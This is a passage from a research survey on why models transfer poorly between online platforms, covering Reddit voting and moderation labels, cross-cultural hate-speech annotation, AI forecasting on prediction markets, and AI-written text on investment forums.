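The census test also shows why the middle term can be large even when standards are the same. The same recorded facts predicted employment differently in Maryland because the data left out education, not because people there have a different idea of what counts as a job.

Author reputation could have the same effect on votes. Suppose that, on two forums, a certain kind of post succeeds 80% of the time when a well-known user writes it and 20% of the time when a newcomer does. If well-known users write half of these posts on one forum, the success rate there is 50%. If they write a tenth on the other, it is 26%. A model given only the text would receive different labels for similar posts, even though both forums treat each kind of author the same way.

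*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in medicine. A trait such as age can affect both a disease and the test for it, so the link between the test and the disease changes with the mix of patients. In one simulation, 40% of the training population had the trait. A model that ignored the trait did worse than guessing when more than 80% of the target population had it. A model that included the trait did as well as one built for the target population.

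Including a trait can make the model less reliable if the trait is only correlated with the disease and that correlation changes between populations. But reputation probably affects votes directly, because some readers upvote names they recognise, so it makes sense to include it, as Goyal and colleagues did in their study of the language of approval.

Moderators can also remove comments for reasons unrelated to their wording. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined public moderation logs from 24 subreddits. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put the whole thread under review, and moderators removed some others because the author's account was too new or had too little karma. Two forums with identical rules about wording could therefore appear to disagree because one puts more threads under review.

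### How noisy labels lower a score

Votes and removals also contain errors. Suppose that two forums share a standard and a model applies it correctly to 90% of posts on each. Accidents of timing and attention flip 5% of the recorded labels on one forum and 20% on the other. The model's scores are

5% flipped: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

20% flipped: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74

The second part of each sum counts the cases where a flipped label matches a wrong answer. The scores differ by 12 points although the model is equally good on both forums. Even a perfect model would score only 95% on one and 80% on the other. DISDE wouldn't solve this problem. If the two forums had the same mix of texts, it would attribute all 12 points to the middle term, because the noise changes how often a given text gets each label.

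The transfer gap is a fairer measure here, because a model trained on the noisy forum has the same ceiling. If that model also judges 90% of posts correctly, both models score 74% and the gap is zero. But noise makes real gaps look smaller, so with 20% of labels flipped, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

If researchers know the share of flipped labels, f, they can estimate the model's true accuracy as (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f). For the noisy forum, this gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 90%. This works if flips are random and unrelated to the model's mistakes. But on real forums, flips probably cluster on borderline posts, where the model also makes more mistakes.

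Experiments on Reddit show that chance can affect a post's score. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) found that posts given a random upvote were 24.6% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found that random upvotes had a significant effect in 22% of the top 500 subreddits. Some of the other subreddits may have had too few posts in the experiment to reveal an effect.

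Voters also disagree more in some communities than in others. In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), Reddit's "controversial" flag, which marks comments that draw many votes in both directions, appeared on 11.7% of comments in general-audience communities, 8.2% in r/pakistan and 4.8% in India-aligned communities. A contested comment's final score probably depends more on who happens to see it, so even the best model may predict votes on this subject less accurately in the general-audience communities.

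Moderators also disagree with each other. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 13.5% of moderation actions were part of disputes, in which moderators, human or automated, made opposing decisions. In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One filter for a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". A dataset that recorded the removal but missed the later approval would have the wrong label for that comment.

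AI models did worse on moderation decisions that human moderators disagreed about. The best of six models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had a macro F1 of 0.61 on undisputed decisions and 0.51 on disputed ones, where guessing would score about 0.50. The sample may overstate how common disputes are on Reddit, because the subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs and most were political or controversial.

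### Asking two groups to label the same texts

A more direct test is to have members of both communities label the same texts. Any difference in the labels then can't come from differences in the texts, and the annotators' answers don't depend on when a post appeared or how many votes it already had.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared labels across countries instead of platforms. People in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether each of 1,580 online posts was hateful. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. On average, two countries agreed on 78.8% of the posts, with a range from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

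Two groups from the same country would also disagree sometimes. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 labels, compared their majority votes across the dataset, and repeated the process 100,000 times. The average agreement between countries was 2.58 standard deviations below the average for the random groups, so nationality seems to matter. But the team recruited Singaporeans through one website, Americans through another and everyone else through a third. Singapore's labels tended to differ the most, and some of that difference may reflect who uses each site.

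In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) offer a general way to separate group differences from noise. They divide the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. If agreement is 0.40 within the group and 0.32 with outsiders, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the group has its own standard. If both figures are 0.20, the ratio is 1, and the low agreement is no sign of a group difference. They then shuffle the annotators' group memberships many times to see how often chance alone would produce a ratio as extreme.

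Some communities may not have a single standard. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examined how people labelled slurs that members of the targeted group sometimes reclaim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement within the identity groups ranged from only −0.03 to 0.21 across slurs. A majority vote would therefore poorly predict another member's judgment.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, trained models on each group's labels. Their 6,822 posts were about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

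The researchers trained one Llama model on the insiders' labels and another on the outsiders' labels for the same posts, then tested both against insiders' labels on new posts. The model trained on insiders' labels was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the other. Covariate shift can't explain this 2.9-point transfer gap, because both models learned from the same texts.

The gap is only about 19 of the 669 test posts, which is surprisingly small given that the groups disagreed on more than a quarter of the posts. Much of that disagreement may have been noise that neither model could learn, since two sets of three people will often reach different results by chance. The question may also have brought the labels closer together, because it asked outsiders to judge the effect on the targeted group, not to give their own view. The posts were also machine-written, and people might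 disagree differently about real ones.

Repeating this with forum users could be difficult. *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (2024) tried posting survey questions to subreddits, but moderators removed the posts immediately and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts. It then used annotators who knew the subject well. Such annotators may predict a community's answers well, but their predictions can also reflect stereotypes.

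Researchers can also post the same item on two forums and compare the votes. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), an overview of research on the site, describes an experiment in which researchers submitted 85 images to two subreddits each, with one title that a model rated good and one that it rated bad. This method measures how people vote rather than what they tell a researcher, but timing and early votes can again affect the results. A picture may also do worse the second time because some users have already seen it.

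Models can stand in for the communities when neither approach is practical. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers used classifiers from 100 subreddits, each trained on its own subreddit's comments, to judge the same two million comments, and counted how many would have removed each one. When two classifiers disagree, the moderators of their subreddits might disagree too, or one classifier may be wrong about a kind of comment it has rarely seen.

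## Forecasting platforms, where the world decides the answer

Forecasting platforms ask people for the probability of future events, so the labels come from the outside world, as stock returns do. Two forums can disagree about whether a joke is funny and each be right by its own standards, but an election has the same winner on every platform. Different community standards are therefore unlikely to explain why a model forecasts well on one platform and badly on another. A platform's incentives can still affect which questions people ask, how the wording defines the outcome, and what probability the crowd settles on.

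### Four platforms and their questions

Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Manifold users bet play money. Polymarket and Kalshi users trade contracts for real money. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so journalists often report a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), Polymarket runs on a blockchain and its users trade under pseudonyms, while Kalshi operates under a US federal regulator and requires named accounts. Kalshi also limits how much a trader can hold and charges a fee that peaks at about 1.75 cents for a contract priced at 50 cents.

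Rewards can distort forecasts even though they don't change the events. A contest that pays only the top forecasters encourages gambling, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. If many questions depend on one election, an honest forecaster allows for either candidate winning and will rarely come first. A contestant who treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of an excellent score. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to choosing answers that maximized the chance of winning.

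Platforms also differ in who writes the questions. Manifold lets users ask about their own lives, and Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will I go to the gym today?" Training on world news would not help a model answer that. For *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 language models on Manifold questions and excluded some, including one about whether its writer would smoke weed before January 2026. Another excluded question would resolve in favour of whichever side had the most holders when the market closed, so the platform's users would decide the answer rather than events in the outside world.

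Real money doesn't guarantee reliable labels either. According to Paleka and colleagues, Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. Labels can also depend on how a question is worded. If one platform counts a new phone's announcement as its launch and another counts only the first sale, the same event could resolve to yes on one and no on the other. That would be a conditional shift, though probably a rarer one than the disagreements between Reddit's moderators.

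The platforms differ more in their topics. ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasting, takes questions from three of the four platforms. The table gives the percentage of each platform's questions on each topic, calculated from counts that Paleka and colleagues reproduce.

| Topic | Manifold | Metaculus | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17 | 2 | 51 |
| Politics and government | 4 | 18 | 21 |
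| Economics and business | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Science and technology | 18 | 24 | 2 |
| Security and defence | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| Everything else | 55 | 33 | 8 |

This covariate shift can change a model's score substantially. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and no other information. On questions resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.126 for weather and 0.195 for sports. The four Claude models in the study scored between 0.183 and 0.192 overall, so the topic mattered much more than the choice of Claude model.

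Some of that difference may come from how the Brier score works. If a share *b* of events happen, a forecaster who always answers *b* gets an average score of *b*(1 − *b*). In Le's data, 40.2% of Kalshi's political contracts resolved to yes, compared with 30.7% of Polymarket's. A forecaster who always answered with the platform's rate would score 0.240 on Kalshi and 0.213 on Polymarket, and would seem to forecast better on Polymarket. The transfer gap avoids this problem because it compares two models on the same questions.

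### The same models on two exchanges

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let six leading AI models trade with real money. Each model started with $10,000 on Kalshi on January 12 and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes until March 9. From February 9, the models also traded on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues report average returns of −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on Polymarket, and conclude that a platform's design profoundly affects which models succeed.

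The paper states that both averages cover February 9 to March 9, but the Kalshi figure, a loss of 22.6%, doesn't fit its tables. The six returns for the full 57 days average −24.0%, and the average account had already lost 13.8% by February 14. It lost about 12% of what remained between then and March 9. To lose 22.6% from February 9, the average account would have needed about $9,800 on that date and then lost 12% in five days. That is very unlikely, since one model had been losing money steadily since mid-January. The Kalshi figure probably covers most or all of the 57 days. A fairer comparison is between a loss of about 12% on Kalshi in the last 23 days and a loss of 1.1% on Polymarket in four weeks.

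Even the smaller contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the platforms' incentives. On Kalshi, the models had to choose from a fixed list of 29 market series, and weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. On Polymarket, they could search the whole exchange and had extra tools for finding markets, making plans and recording their beliefs.

The models also traded about a third as often on Polymarket, making 481 trades in four weeks, compared with 2,916 in 57 days on Kalshi. One model made no Polymarket trades, and its return of zero made the average loss look smaller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found more favourable prices there.

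Comparing the models with one another removes some of these problems, because they all faced the same conditions on a given exchange. In the table, the win rate is the percentage of a model's positions that made money, counting only those it held until the question resolved.

| Model | Kalshi return (%) | Polymarket return (%) | Kalshi win rate | Polymarket win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0 | −0.09 | 30.9 | 10.5 |
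| Grok 4.20 | −20.0 | −1.85 | 51.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5 | −0.42 | 48.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9 | −2.68 | 41.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5 | −1.81 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8 | 0.00 | 15.4 | no trades |

The five models that traded on both exchanges rank in the same order by win rate on each, except that GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro swap places. Something about the models seems to carry over, but it may be trading style rather than skill. A model that buys contracts at 80 cents will win more often than one that buys at 10 cents, without necessarily making more money. GLM-4.7 had the lowest win rate on Polymarket but lost almost nothing. The samples are also small. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades on Polymarket, so its 71.4% win rate must come from either 7 or 14 settled positions.

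A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 6.02% on Polymarket in three days and made no trades on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it performs better with open searching than with a fixed list. But it traded with simulated money, and its orders always went through, whereas real orders often failed because nobody would take the other side. Three days is also too short to separate skill from luck.

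### How a model can seem to forecast

A model can score well on a forecasting platform by repeating what people there already believe. Their forecasts may be in its training data or search results. Paleka and colleagues point to a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023, so a model could copy their probability.

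A model could appear to transfer between platforms when it is only copying other people's forecasts. Suppose researchers train a model on Kalshi and test it on Metaculus with web access. If it finds and repeats the Metaculus crowd's forecast, it will do about as well as the crowd, even if nothing it learned on Kalshi carries over. ForecastBench is especially vulnerable to this problem because it scores unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast.

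Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it. Trading with real money is a similar test. The models in *Prediction Arena* could see the market price and could profit only by disagreeing with it and being right.

The way researchers select questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher who collects resolved questions in 2025 can include this one only if the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A model could use the date of the test to infer this without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had resolved early and needed no forecasting. One was whether Sudan would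 experience a civil war before 2036. Platforms with many distant deadlines probably reveal more answers this way than those with daily contracts, which could make a model look better on the former.

Questions written from old news have a related weakness, because the news mostly reports things that happened and rarely mentions unsurprising things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from news articles.

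Models may also remember a question's outcome from their training data. On Douven's Manifold questions, the most advanced models' lead over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% when the test used only questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

### Training on one source and testing on another

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. One language model wrote questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Another rejected flawed questions and removed hints that revealed the answer. OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters, then learned by trial and error. For each question it gave an answer and a probability, *q*, that the answer was right. Chandak and colleagues scored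 it with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

right answer: 1 − (1 − *q*)²

wrong answer: −*q*²

An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong. During training, each right answer earned an extra point. Without that point, the model learned to answer "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned little.

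On 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, OpenForecaster did better than some much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but worse than GPT-OSS-120B. OpenForecaster's final training data also included 2,000 Metaculus questions, so this isn't a clean test of transfer from news to Metaculus.

A smaller experiment comes closer. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of the same Qwen model on questions from Forbes articles, on resolved Manifold questions, or on both. They tested the copies on questions from the Guardian, scored as above, and on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

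| Training questions | Score on Guardian questions | Result on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 from Forbes | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 20,000 from Manifold | 0.004 | Improved |
| 10,000 from each | 0.065 | Improved |

Training on Manifold's play-money questions helped on Metaculus, where people earn points. Training on Forbes questions helped on Guardian questions, but training on news questions alone did not help on Metaculus. Manifold and Metaculus may have more in common with each other than with the news, but the question format also differed. Manifold and Metaculus questions asked for the probability of a yes, while the news questions asked for a name or a place. Repeating the experiment with the Forbes questions turned into yes-or-no questions would show how much of the failure was due to format.

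The experiment also lacks a model trained on 20,000 Metaculus questions, so nobody can calculate a transfer gap from it. The gain from Manifold may come from learning to give lower probabilities rather than from better foresight. If most of the Metaculus questions resolved to no, lower probabilities could have improved both accuracy and Brier score. A comparison with a constant forecast would help rule this out.

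Halawi and colleagues had earlier tuned a system on questions from five platforms, including Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. Only 70 of the 3,762 training questions came from Polymarket, compared with 300 of the 914 test questions. The system had a Brier score of 0.179 on the whole test set, against 0.149 for the platforms' crowds. Its score may have been much worse on the Polymarket questions, where it had to rely most on what it had learned from other platforms.

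#### A model trained on Polymarket prices

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on 512 of Polymarket's most heavily traded questions. The closer a model's forecast was to the current market price, the higher its reward. Levy used prices because a single outcome is a noisy label. The correct probability of rolling a six is one in six, but if the die lands on six, a reward based on the outcome would be higher for a forecast of 100% than for the correct one.

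Levy tested how much this noise matters by taking school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treating each answer as a percentage chance. An answer of 30, for example, became 100 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. Luck in these random labels could decide whether training worked. In one run, the model trained on them ended up closer to a model trained on the true answers, while in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for using the right format.

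After training on Polymarket prices, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched those prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Prices served as the correct answers in both training and testing, so this result measures agreement with Polymarket's traders. The model may have learned to forecast events or to imitate the traders, including their mistakes. A test on Metaculus questions, scored by what actually happened, could help show which.

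### How close models come to the market

In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared recent models' forecasts with market prices on 150 questions, 104 from Kalshi and 46 from Polymarket. The questions opened for testing on September 14, 2026 and closed within two weeks. Every two days, the team searched for evidence with four commercial search services and saved the results. Once the outcomes were known, the models read the saved results in order and gave a forecast at each step. The team removed any result that showed the market price, so the models couldn't copy it.

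Searching after the event would have been easier but much less reliable. The team repeated the searches for 60 resolved questions, using filters meant to exclude newer pages. With the worst-affected service, the results effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash got a Brier score of 0.080 with those results, far better than the market's.

The table gives Brier scores for the last forecast before each event, with the saved evidence from one search service and without any evidence.

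| Forecaster | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.266 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |
| Market price | 0.176 | |

Without evidence, every model scored worse than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25. With evidence, every model beat that score, but none matched the market. Stronger models exist, so the gap with the market may already be smaller.

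The gap depended heavily on the topic. More than half of the forecasts were about the winners, margins or total scores of sports matches, and on those the models came within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales, review scores and economics. Before the team balanced the sample, sports made up 92.2% of the candidate questions from Kalshi and 95.5% of those from Polymarket. A random sample from either exchange would probably have made the models look almost as good as the market.

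The forecasts also depended on the evidence the model received. Switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027. Tao and colleagues took the forecasts that were furthest behind the market, told Gemini the outcomes, and had it look for the cause. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misread evidence. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales. Traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. A model may therefore do worse on one platform than on another because its search service covers the first platform's topics poorly.

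Tao and colleagues did not report separate scores for Kalshi and Polymarket, so their results can't show whether the models were closer to the market on one exchange than on the other.

### What a price means on each exchange

Comparing a model with the market works best if prices mean the same thing everywhere. Le checked this with 353 million trades made on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le estimated two numbers, *a* and *b*, in this formula:

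log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the price in dollars and *P* is the chance that the event happens. When *a* is 0, prices match how often events happen if *b* is 1, and are too close to 50% if *b* is above 1. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a week before closing, *b* was 1.83. With *a* at 0, a contract priced at 70 cents would have had an 83% chance of paying out.

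The table shows average values of *b* for the three subjects that Le could compare. It leaves out the last three hours before closing, when the timing of Polymarket trades is unreliable.

| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| Sports | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.12 | 1.06 |

With *a* at 0 again, a political contract priced at 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 80% on Kalshi and 77% on Polymarket. A sports contract at the same price on Kalshi corresponds to about 73%. The same price can therefore correspond to different chances on different exchanges, but the subject seems to matter more.

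In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that *b* was higher for larger trades, a pattern that may be peculiar to that exchange. It was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Averaged over different times before closing, the difference was 0.53. The difference on Polymarket was smaller, with a plausible range of −0.31 to 1.12 once Le allowed for many trades belonging to the same market. That range includes both zero and Kalshi's 0.53, so the data don't establish that the exchanges differ. Even a real difference might come from the questions rather than from fees, regulation or anonymity, because the two exchanges listed different political contracts.

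These pricing errors affect any claim that a model beats the market. A program that took past political prices and moved them away from 50% would probably have beaten the market on both exchanges without knowing anything about politics. On Kalshi's weather contracts, where prices in the final two days were too extreme, the same adjustment would have made the forecasts worse.

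## Separating the effect of a platform's rules from its users, topics and format

The returns in *Prediction Arena* couldn't isolate the effect of either exchange's design, and most comparisons of two platforms have the same problem. If a model trained on Seeking Alpha does badly on WallStreetBets, the cause may be Seeking Alpha's editors, but it may also be differences in the users' experience, the companies they discuss, or the length of what they write. A typical Seeking Alpha article is more than ten times as long as a typical WallStreetBets post.

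### AI-written text on two investment forums

Hirshleifer and colleagues compared the two forums from December 2022 to December 2024. They kept 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles that focused on one company. From almost 970,000 WallStreetBets posts and comments, they kept 64,848 that had more than 50 words and named a single stock.

Their detector, GPTZero, estimates the probability that a text was written by AI, a person or both. They tested it on 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT and on 17,124 texts that three AI models had written from news articles in the style of one forum or the other. GPTZero was right 98% of the time, but a detector that labeled every text as AI would have been right about 90% of the time.

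The AI texts in this test were also roughly 170 to 260 words long, while the real articles averaged 1,454 words and the WallStreetBets texts averaged 114. Other researchers found that GPTZero wrongly flags at most 1% of medium and long human-written passages as AI-generated. That is reassuring for Seeking Alpha, but half of the WallStreetBets texts had 79 words or fewer, and GPTZero may be less reliable on those.

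On Seeking Alpha, when an AI-written article was one standard deviation more positive, the stock's return relative to the market was about 0.20 percentage points higher over the next five trading days. When an article by a person was one standard deviation more positive, the return was 0.15 points lower. The 0.35-point difference did not reverse in the following five days. On WallStreetBets, AI authorship made no clear difference to how well sentiment predicted returns.

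In the five trading days after AI-written posts on WallStreetBets, trading volume was 0.086 standard deviations higher and volatility was 0.074 standard deviations higher, although the volatility result is statistically weak. The odds of an extreme one-day gain were 44% higher. AI-written articles on Seeking Alpha preceded no significant change in volume or volatility.

Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that a platform's governance, incentives and norms shape what AI does there. The evidence that the forums differ is weaker than it sounds, because finding a significant effect on one and not on the other doesn't show that the two effects differ. For returns, the estimates are 0.35 on Seeking Alpha and −0.18 on WallStreetBets, a difference of 0.53. If the samples are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold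 for significance.

It is also unclear whether the AI-written posts caused any of the trading. AI use on WallStreetBets was 44% to 55% higher after heavy buying by small investors, so these posts tended to appear when a stock was already popular. The study measured the rise in volume against a period that ended 11 trading days before the post, so a surge that began a week before the post would count as part of what followed it. On Seeking Alpha, by contrast, authors used AI 22% more when they wrote about a company they hadn't covered in the past six months. AI-written texts on the two forums may therefore precede different market outcomes because people write them in different situations.

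### Why two platforms can't isolate a rule

The forums differ in many ways besides their rules. The first four rows of the table describe the study's data, and the last two describe each forum's wider user base, based on Seeking Alpha's own figures and a 2020 survey of WallStreetBets users.

| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 1,454 | 114 |
| Authors | 1,998 | 28,563 |
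| Average texts per author | 28.8 | 2.3 |
| Average value of the companies covered | $14 billion | $27 billion |
| Age of users | 46 on average | 72% under 29 |
| Income of users | $321,000 per household | 47% earn under $50,000 |

Any of these differences could explain why AI-written text preceded different market outcomes. Statistical adjustment can't remove all of them, because the two platforms barely overlap on some. Three-quarters of the Seeking Alpha articles had at least 1,022 words, while three-quarters of the WallStreetBets texts had at most 119, so few texts are similar enough in length to compare. About 90% of the WallStreetBets texts were comments rather than original posts. Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated their analyses of AI use and readers' responses using only original posts, but not their analyses of returns, volume or volatility.

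They also measured sentiment with a different list of positive and negative words on each forum, since the standard financial list lacks Reddit's slang and emojis. This is sensible, but one list may measure sentiment better than the other.

Comparing two forums can't show which rule matters if several rules differ at once, even if the forums have identical users and formats. Rules on review, disclosure and payment can each be present or absent, so there are eight combinations, and two platforms cover only two of them. Hirshleifer and colleagues name editorial oversight, user sophistication, incentives and community norms as possible causes.

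### Attention and sentiment across investment platforms

Cookson, Lu, Mullins and Niessner compared Twitter, Seeking Alpha and StockTwits, a site for short posts about stocks (cited in Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024, *Finfluencers*). They found that attention, meaning how much users discuss each stock, was highly correlated across the platforms, but sentiment was not.

A model that uses the number of posts about a company to predict trading might therefore transfer fairly well between platforms, since the same companies tend to attract discussion on each of them. Sentiment is harder to transfer. A model could classify the sentiment of every Seeking Alpha article correctly and still be wrong about the mood on StockTwits, because the users there may disagree with Seeking Alpha's authors.

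Sentiment could also appear to differ because the model misclassifies one platform's jokes or slang. Annotators could check this by labeling a sample of posts from each site as optimistic or pessimistic. If the model's labels match theirs equally well on both sites, any remaining difference in sentiment probably reflects what users think.

A model that reads sentiment correctly may still fail to predict returns. Kakhbod and colleagues analysed 72 million StockTwits posts by more than 29,000 users. They estimated that following the advice of 28% of these users would have led to above-normal returns, while following another 55% would have led to below-normal ones. The less skilled users had more followers. Positive posts tended to precede gains when skilled users wrote them and losses when the most visible users did.

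Kakhbod and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate that 56% of Seeking Alpha's authors correctly predict returns. The percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different statistical methods. But if authors on one platform are more skilled, a model that learned there to predict gains from optimistic posts could lose money on the other. A model trained to predict follower counts on StockTwits might even learn to rate bad advice above good advice.

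### A rule change on one platform

One way to isolate a rule's effect is to find a platform that changed the rule and little else. Seeking Alpha, for example, banned AI-written articles at the end of November 2023. The share of articles detected as AI-written fell from a peak of 13.7% to about 3% after March 2024. The detected share kept rising on WallStreetBets, which had no such ban, so a general loss of interest in AI probably does not explain the fall. However, some Seeking Alpha authors may have kept using AI and edited the text until the detector missed it.

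Hirshleifer and colleagues compared articles from before and after the ban. Before it, the average probability that an article was AI-written was 4.2 percentage points higher when the author covered an unfamiliar company. Afterwards, the difference was 0.5 points and no longer statistically significant. AI-written articles drew about 14% fewer comments than others before the ban, but there was no clear difference afterwards.

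The comparison counts everything after October 31, 2023 as post-ban, although the paper's own chart dates the policy to November 30. It also covers AI use and readers' comments but not stock returns, so it doesn't show whether the ban changed how well sentiment predicted returns.

For a transfer test, researchers could train one model on articles from before the ban and another on the same number from after it, then test both on unseen articles from after the ban. The editors, payment rules and article format would be much the same in both periods, but the market and the AI tools available to authors would differ.

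WallStreetBets could help show how much of the gap comes from the passage of time. Suppose the older Seeking Alpha model scores 0.08 lower than the newer one, and the same comparison on WallStreetBets gives a gap of 0.05. Only the remaining 0.03 could then be due to the ban. This assumes that both forums would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which is doubtful because AI-written text was becoming more common on WallStreetBets. The ban affected only about one article in ten, so its effect on a model might be too small to detect.

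A rule that a platform removes and later restores offers a better test, because a steady trend is unlikely to reverse just when the rule returns. Reddit may provide such a test. It dropped its awards in September 2023 and brought some of them back in May 2024, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025). If a model trained on votes from before September 2023 did worse while the awards were gone and recovered after they returned, the awards would be a plausible cause. But users had rarely given gold awards, and the awards that returned weren't identical to the old ones.

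Lambert and colleagues used 11 million Reddit posts to compare users who had received gold or many upvotes with similar users who hadn't. The rewarded users' later posts had 57% higher scores, and these users posted 2% more per day. This suggests that rewards affect the people who receive them, but both groups posted under the same rules, so the comparison can't show what would happen if Reddit changed its reward system.

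### One community on two platforms

Another approach is to follow one community across two platforms, which keeps the subject roughly constant. In *Differences in the Toxic Language of Cross-Platform Communities*, Singh, Ghafouri and colleagues compared 15 communities that had both a subreddit and a server on Discord, a group chat service. They found the pairs through links from popular subreddits to their Discord servers, then collected about seven months of messages from 2022. An existing classifier labelled each sentence as hateful or not.

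Every community had a higher share of hateful sentences on Discord than on Reddit, with averages of 15.3% and 3.0%. Topic is unlikely to explain the difference, because the flagged sentences covered similar subjects on both platforms. The communities scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix of topics.

However, the users were mostly different. About 13% of the Discord users in a creative writing community also appeared in its subreddit under the same name, as did about 8% in the horror story community nosleep. The history subreddit had 17 million subscribers, while its Discord server had 3,500. A few people could also have a large effect on how toxic a Discord community was, because the most toxic 5% of users produced between 38% and 85% of its toxic content. On Reddit, the most toxic 5% produced between 15% and 44%.

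The classifier may have added to the difference. Discord sentences averaged about 7 words, compared with 12 on Reddit, and short messages give a classifier little context. It flagged the Discord sentence "damn slowchat", which looks like a harmless complaint about a limit on how often people can post. The study assumes that the classifier works equally well on both platforms, which is itself an assumption about transfer.

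Researchers could use these pairs to test a removal model without changing the topic, by training it on a community's subreddit and testing it on the same community's Discord server. Labels would be hard to find, since Singh and colleagues recorded moderator removals on only five of the 15 Discord servers, and very few on those. Annotators would have to judge messages from both platforms by one standard. Any remaining gap in performance could come from the users or the chat format as well as the rules.

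### Random assignment

Randomly assigning users to different rules makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

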